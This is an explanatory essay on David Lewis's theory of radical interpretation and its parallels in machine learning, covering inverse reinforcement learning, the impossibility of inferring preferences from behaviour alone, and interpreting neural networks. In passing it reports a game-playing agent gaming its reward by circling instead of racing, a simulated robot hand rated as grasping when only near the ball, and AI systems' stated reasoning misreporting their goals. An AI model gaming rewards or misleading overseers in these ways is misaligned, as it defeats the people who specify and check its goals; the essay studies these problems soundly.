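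The theorem for Jeffrey's decision theory, the version Lewis cited, is weaker. In Jeffrey's theory, Karl ranks pieces of news by how welcome they would be. His ranking constrains the *product* of each item's probability and utility, but usually cannot separate the two. In an invented example, Karl is waiting to hear about his job:

| | Credence, reading C | Utility, reading C | Credence, reading D | Utility, reading D |
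|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.3 | 3 | 0.45 | 2 |
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.3 | −3 | 0.15 | −6 |

On both readings the products are 0.9, 0 and −0.9. Karl also ranks less specific news the same way on both. Learning only that he will keep a job is worth 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, on reading C, and 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.1, on reading D. Either way it is better news than "no change" and worse than "promotion". Every other comparison is also the same on both readings. Yet Karl thinks promotion less likely than no change on reading C and more likely on reading D.

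Other theorems do single out one set of credences, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that they require too much. Leonard Savage's theorem requires Karl to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same outcome whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. James M. Joyce's requires, in addition to preferences, facts about which propositions Karl is more confident of, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley's requires preferences between conditionals. Karl might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef, but no choice of meals could reveal this preference.

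Even a preference for tea over coffee is an attitude with content, so the interpreter cannot simply find it among the physical facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow that she might arguably infer some preferences from behavior. They mainly object that these preferences would not determine Karl's beliefs, and that she could not infer the preferences that would.

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem. Lewis did say in a 1993 letter that the project of recovering credences and utilities from choices between gambles had inspired both him and Davidson. But he never claimed that preferences alone settle what a person believes, and not everyone takes that for granted. Even if Karl were perfectly rational, his preferences would only have to fit *at least one* coherent set of credences and utilities. He would not need all the extra preferences that mathematicians assume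 to prove that exactly one set fits.

This reply works for the 1974 text as well as the later theory, because Lewis could already use the principle of Charity to choose between readings that preferences leave open. For example, if Karl's manager has told him that promotions are rare this year, reading C fits Charity better.

Elliott also doubts that choices reveal preferences as simply as such theorems need. Suppose Karl is cycling toward another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. His first preference is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other cyclist move, and his last is to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we would have to take away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl learned that he could not change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice would then be the opposite of his actual preference.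 We can interpret his choice correctly only if we take account of what he has learned.

### Evidence and options

Relying on Charity brings back Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection that the interpreter must first know the content of Karl's evidence. This may be circular, because people's expectations sometimes affect what they see. If Karl takes a distant shape for a bus because he expects one, the evidence that was supposed to determine his beliefs already depends partly on them.

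Williams avoids the circle by fixing the content of perception in the bottom layer, before introducing belief. Lewis instead defined all the mental states together, using a method he credited to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose common sense recognized only three mental states, L, M and N. We write down everything people take for granted about what causes these states, how they affect each other and what behavior they lead to. Then we replace the three names with variables. M is whatever comes second in a trio of states that stand in all, or nearly all, of those relations. We can define M without first identifying L or N, just as we can solve *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4 without first knowing *x* or *y*.

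For perception, this means a state counts as an experience of something round partly because round things normally cause it and partly because it normally leads to the belief that something round is there. Karl's later behavior is therefore relevant to the question of what he saw.

Descriptions of behavior can also include mental facts implicitly. If we say that a player kicked the ball to her teammate, we imply something about what she was trying to do. Lewis replied that we can give a neutral description that ordinary people could recognize as correct. Her body moved in a way that would have sent the ball to her teammate, given flat ground, normal gravity, a ball in front of her and a teammate some distance away. The same could be true of a mindless contraption thrashing about in space.

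The reply about perception is a better defense of the later theory than of the 1974 text, which, as Elliott concedes, suggests settling the evidence first and then interpreting the rest.

Defining everything together also has a drawback, because each thing the interpreter stops treating as given becomes another unknown, and more unknowns can mean more solutions. If she can reinterpret what Karl sees along with what he believes, more perverse readings become possible. Williams's bottom layer gives her something fixed to work from, but it makes the whole theory depend on a satisfactory account of functions.

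Karl's options raise a similar problem. Rationalization requires comparing what he does with his alternatives, and it seems that an act should count as an alternative only if he believes he can do it. Williams imagined an agent who is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is whatever she actually does. Since she sees no alternatives, her act has the highest expected utility. An interpreter could describe anybody this way, ascribe any desires at all, and still satisfy Rationalization perfectly.

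Williams wants to settle what an agent's options are before settling her beliefs. Elliott thinks this is unnecessary because the interpreter can work out both together. Someone whose life has been full of ordinary hesitation and changes of mind would not reasonably end up certain that she never had an alternative, so the constraints on how people learn from experience count against interpreting her that way. The 1974 text allows for this reply. Lewis asked only for a "suitable" set of alternatives, without saying that it had to be settled in advance, and his favored method applied Rationalization and Charity together.

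### Would the best interpretation leave any mistakes?

People make many mistakes, but it is hard to see how Karl could if his beliefs and desires are whichever ones make him most rational. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An interpreter determined to make these people rational could suppose that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, and some may have. But if the interpreter always had to prefer an explanation like this, she would be ruling out mistakes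 by definition.

Elliott finds no passage where Lewis said that the correct interpretation maximizes rationality. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis required only "near-enough rationality". He distinguished departures from ideal rationality that common sense would not lead us to expect from those it would, such as overlooking things or reasoning badly when tired. An interpretation is no worse for attributing these ordinary mistakes to someone.

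This defense fits the 1974 text only in part. Lewis required people to conform only roughly to his standard of rationality, but the standard was to maximize expected utility. Every ordinary lapse therefore counted against an interpretation, even if Charity sometimes outweighed it. He did not build such lapses into the standard, although he had the idea by 1968. Elliott quotes a letter from that year in which Lewis said that ideal rationality takes enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so we "cut corners".

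As Smithies and colleagues read Lewis, to have beliefs people must be as rational as we assume when we predict and explain each other's behavior. They think this view is consistent with the experimental results. Results like those of the Linda experiment surprised people, which suggests that we ordinarily overestimate how rational we are, but Lewis allowed a state to count as a belief if it came close enough to playing the expected role.

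Smithies and colleagues reject his view for another reason. In Capgras delusion, a patient insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his spouse. Some patients are hostile to the supposed impostor, while others live contentedly with her and show no concern for the wife they say is missing. Smithies and colleagues think that all of these patients believe what they say, because they feel convinced of it. They then imagine a patient who feels the same conviction, but with no basis for it in his evidence and no sensible effect on anything he says or does. They see no contradiction in this case, in a person whose beliefs are all like this, or in a whole species of such people.

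Thanks to the 1983 postscript, Lewis could accept the patient, and even the person whose beliefs are all like this, as exceptions among normal humans, but he could not accept the species. He held that stories about mental states that habitually break the rules stop making sense at some indefinite point. Smithies and colleagues answer that members of this species would feel just as we do when we are convinced of something. But if the feeling has no sensible connection with wives, impostors or anything the patient says, it is hard to see what makes it a conviction that his wife is an impostor rather than about something else. Smithies and colleagues suggest that the character of the feeling may help to settle this, but leave a theory of content for another occasion. Lewis was trying to explain what gives Karl's beliefs their content, and that question remains open even if Smithies and colleagues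 are right that members of the species have beliefs.

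## Does inferring human preferences by machine face the same problem?

Computer scientists who want AI systems to learn what people want face a problem much like Lewis's. Their best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward function it is pursuing. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot determine the reward function, because any reward function is compatible with anything a person does. Designers therefore have to assume something about what people want or how rational they are, and Lewis's constraints are assumptions of that kind.

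### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a computer learns by trial and error which policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) has the highest expected total:

r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action taken, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but not for scrambling an egg, and a careless reward function can produce behavior its designer didn't want. Mindermann and Armstrong mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it scored more by crashing round in circles.

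Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A machine that only copies people can do no better than they do, but one that infers their goals may achieve those goals better, or in situations nobody has demonstrated. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the largest published application used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

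Most IRL methods assume that people choose optimally, apart from random noise. Even then, more than one reward function fits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity for a standard kind of noise. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy just when, for some function Φ of the situation,

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and E stands for the expected value. The added terms work like a payment for entering a situation and an equal charge for leaving it. Over a whole course of action they cancel out, except for a charge on the starting point, which nothing the agent does can change. A similar theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a broader class of problems and adds that rewards can also differ freely in cases that never arise.

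Mindermann and Armstrong did not think this kind of ambiguity was serious, since watching a rational agent in enough different environments can remove it. But the theorems assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if we are wrong about that, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

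### Planner and reward

Mindermann and Armstrong therefore treated the link between reward and behavior as a second unknown. They called this link the planner, which maps the agent's reward function to its policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose Karl is offered cake or salad and takes the cake. At least three pairs fit:

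| Karl is | How he chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What he would like to be served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict Karl's choice perfectly, so a machine could use any of them to predict what he will do, but it couldn't choose among them arbitrarily if it had to order his lunch.

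The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward. More data does not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what Karl would do in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong also applied an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how badly a machine might do if it cannot narrow down the reward function. Whatever policy the machine adopts, its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible under some reward function.

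### Does simplicity help?

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. They found that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits Karl's whole policy:

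- a planner that always outputs Karl's policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Karl actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Karl actually does and 0 for anything else.

This is because applying the planner to the reward function in the shortest program for any pair that fits gives Karl's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the absurd pairs. None of them can therefore be much longer than the shortest. It also takes hardly any extra code to reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the sensible pair, the one that matches our judgments about what Karl wants and where he goes wrong. The result is a Karl who hates everything we think he wants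 and is exactly as bad at avoiding it as we think he is at getting it.

Both results depend on a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single character 0. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjectured that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argued that a sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and this "anchoring" seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person. And despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behavior.

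These arguments make it likely that the sensible pair is complex, but Karl's policy is complex too, and every pair has to reproduce it. An explanation can contain more information than the data and still be the shortest way to write the data down. The law of gravity and the planets' starting positions take up less space than a table of all their later positions, though the law also implies where the planets would have gone from a different start. If Karl's brain pursues certain wants in a biased way, describing the wants and biases might be the shortest way to describe what he does. The absurd pairs would then be a little longer, which can matter because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because a program that looks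 for the lowest number doesn't have to be longer than one that looks for the highest.

### Lewis's constraints as normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong do not cite Lewis, but we can apply his constraints to their examples. Rationalization excludes the anti-rational reading, because on that reading Karl should have taken the salad. Lewis's decision-theoretic version of the constraint does not exclude the indifferent reading, on which Karl wants nothing, even though he would then have no reason to take the cake. It only requires an act to be at least tied for best, and all of Karl's options would be tied. Charity has to exclude that reading, because in Karl's place we would want something.

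Rationalization cannot exclude the pair on which Karl wants whatever he does, because that pair makes him perfectly rational. If he takes the cake, groans, and throws half of it away, then on this reading he wanted to do each of these things for its own sake when he did it. Only a limit on what people can want for its own sake excludes this reading, just as it excludes a basic desire to get wet on one particular Tuesday.

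Lewis's constraints are thus assumptions about what an agent wants, or how rational it is, that cannot be learned from its behavior alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about each other's preferences and lapses in rationality. Lewis tried to write these shared assumptions down in his general theory of persons.

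The two projects still differ, because Lewis asked what makes it true that Karl wants cake, while Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer could infer. If Lewis was right that the constraints define desire, the reversed pair doesn't count as a theory of Karl's desires, so we need no further assumption to reject it. Armstrong took another view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he argued that having preferences is an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about an agent. He wrote that an AI that predicted people perfectly might conclude that they were fully rational, and "It would not be wrong." A commenter objected that although we can choose whether hotter things get higher or lower numbers, one thing is still hotter than another. Lewis, who called himself a realist about desires, would probably have agreed with the commenter.

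Lewis also had to work out Karl's beliefs, which Mindermann and Armstrong's framework treats as part of the planner. In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Another difference is that Lewis let the interpreter use facts about what goes on inside Karl, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong's observer has only the agent's policy and environment.

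### Attempts to supply the assumptions

Before the 2018 theorem, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allowed for false beliefs and one bias. The agents it models may discount a reward at a delay of d by dividing it by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, such an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to it now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same agent plans to wait for the $110, then changes its mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

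In one example, an agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. A "naive" agent does this because it fails to foresee the temptation, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid the store. Given the agent's path, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of desires, beliefs, impatience and noise.

In one test, the agent ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts, but the program gave a 59% probability that it preferred the cafe. Of 50 people shown the same paths, 54% agreed with the program, though the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. Other experiments gave better evidence that people reason in this way. In one, 120 people rated several explanations of the agent's path, knowing that it had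 accurate information and had earlier seemed to prefer the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

Evans and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance and judged the program by whether it agreed with ordinary people. Lewis gave common sense the same authority, but he thought it helped to define desire, while Evans and colleagues treated it as a provisional standard and wanted to find alternatives.

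Asking people to rate an AI system's behavior, instead of observing how they themselves behave, still requires assumptions. In one early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave it good ratings for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. They treat a rating as a sum of the values the rater puts on different features, with each value weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present.

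Suppose a rater believes the hand is grasping the ball whenever the hand is near the ball. From her ratings, we can learn only the combined value she puts on nearness and grasping. If another camera angle sometimes shows her a gap, her ratings of those videos give the value of nearness alone, and subtracting that from the combined value gives the value of grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough in this way. But they assume we already know what she believes, which Lewis's interpreter had to work out.

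De Font-Reaulx focuses on wants that people never get a chance to show. He has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone can tell that he would not want one there, because it would threaten other things he cares about. He suggests that machines should infer values from other values in the same way. An outcome's value is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and not having it 0, and thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The vaccination would raise her expected value from −4 to −1, so it is worth 3 to her, even if she puts no value on injections themselves.

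This could extend a small initial interpretation a long way, but it does not settle what that interpretation should be. The formula still holds if we reverse the sign of every value, and an anti-rational Miriam, who wants the flu but acts against her desires, will also get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx assumes from the beginning that people act to get what they want.

How many assumptions a machine would need is an open question. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) described an optimistic scenario in which a few labeled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach a machine enough about preferences to learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the examples do not generalize, and the machine treats the novels and papers as just more human behavior to predict. On Lewis's favored method, the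 interpreter avoids this problem by applying Charity before she interprets what Karl says.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong also considered whether it would help to know how a brain produces behavior. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he imagined a person whose offer for an object is three quarters of what she thinks it is worth plus a quarter of a random number she has just heard. Her valuation combines her need for the object, her feelings about it and a comparison with similar things. Her offers are the same whether the number enters through the part that assesses need or through her feelings. In the first case, its influence looks like an error, since the number has nothing to do with what she needs. In the second, she might enjoy naming a number close to one she has just heard.

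*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives another example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she folds. She may expect to win, judging by her cards, and fold because she wants to lose to Bob so that he will like her. Or she may expect to lose, judging by Bob's manner, and fold to keep her money. These two versions of Alice use different internal calculations, but someone still has to say what each calculation represents. Armstrong suggested checking how a calculation changes with experience. If a number in Alice's head rises when Bob looks confident, and she adjusts it in the right direction whenever he shows his cards, it is probably her estimate of how good his hand is. This test is close to applying Lewis's principles of fit.

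Armstrong concluded that normative assumptions are still necessary, but hoped they could be relatively light. Brain scans might provide some of the information for real people.

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* comes closer to Lewis's whole project. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, much like the physical facts that Lewis allowed his interpreter. The machine looks for decision algorithms whose structure matches the causal processes in a person's brain. It chooses the one that best compresses the person's behavior while being as charitable as possible. It then assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols, starting with sense data and building more complex contents through logical and causal relations.

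The requirement to match the brain should exclude a planner that looks up Karl's next move in a list, unless his brain works that way. But what Ku calls charity seems to be mainly about coherence and choosing effective means to one's ends, so it resembles Lewis's Rationalization more than his Charity. It does not obviously exclude strange basic desires. Ku wrote the proposal as code for an infinitely powerful computer, so nobody can run it on a real brain to see whether it excludes them.

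### Interpreting AI systems

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's problem to AI systems. Lewis said that interpreting Karl from complete physical information was not a "real-life task", because nobody has that information. Researchers can have nearly all of it for an artificial neural network, including its structure, its weights, its activity at each step, and how it would respond to other inputs. Chalmers asks how to get from these facts to the system's beliefs and goals, or whatever it has that plays a similar role. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of such states. For a chess program, an entry might give a goal of winning the game and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it.

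Some existing methods do a small part of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The probe could detect whether a given square held a black piece. When researchers changed the activity to correspond to a white piece there, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. Its internal state had the causes and effects one would expect of a belief about the board.

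Goals are harder to identify. The researchers had to know where the pieces were to train the probe, but nobody has that kind of information about a network's real goals. Chalmers found in 2025 that probes did not obviously extend to goals and that it was unclear whether sparse auto-encoders, which break a network's activity into millions of simpler features, could identify them. Some systems write out their reasoning and may state goals there, but these statements are often inaccurate.

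Chalmers also warns that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems. He still expects these systems to do roughly what they believe will achieve their goals, because this is plausibly part of having beliefs and goals. That supports something like Rationalization for machines, but gives much less support to Charity. In the cake example, Rationalization alone could not rule out the interpretation that Karl wants to do whatever he does.
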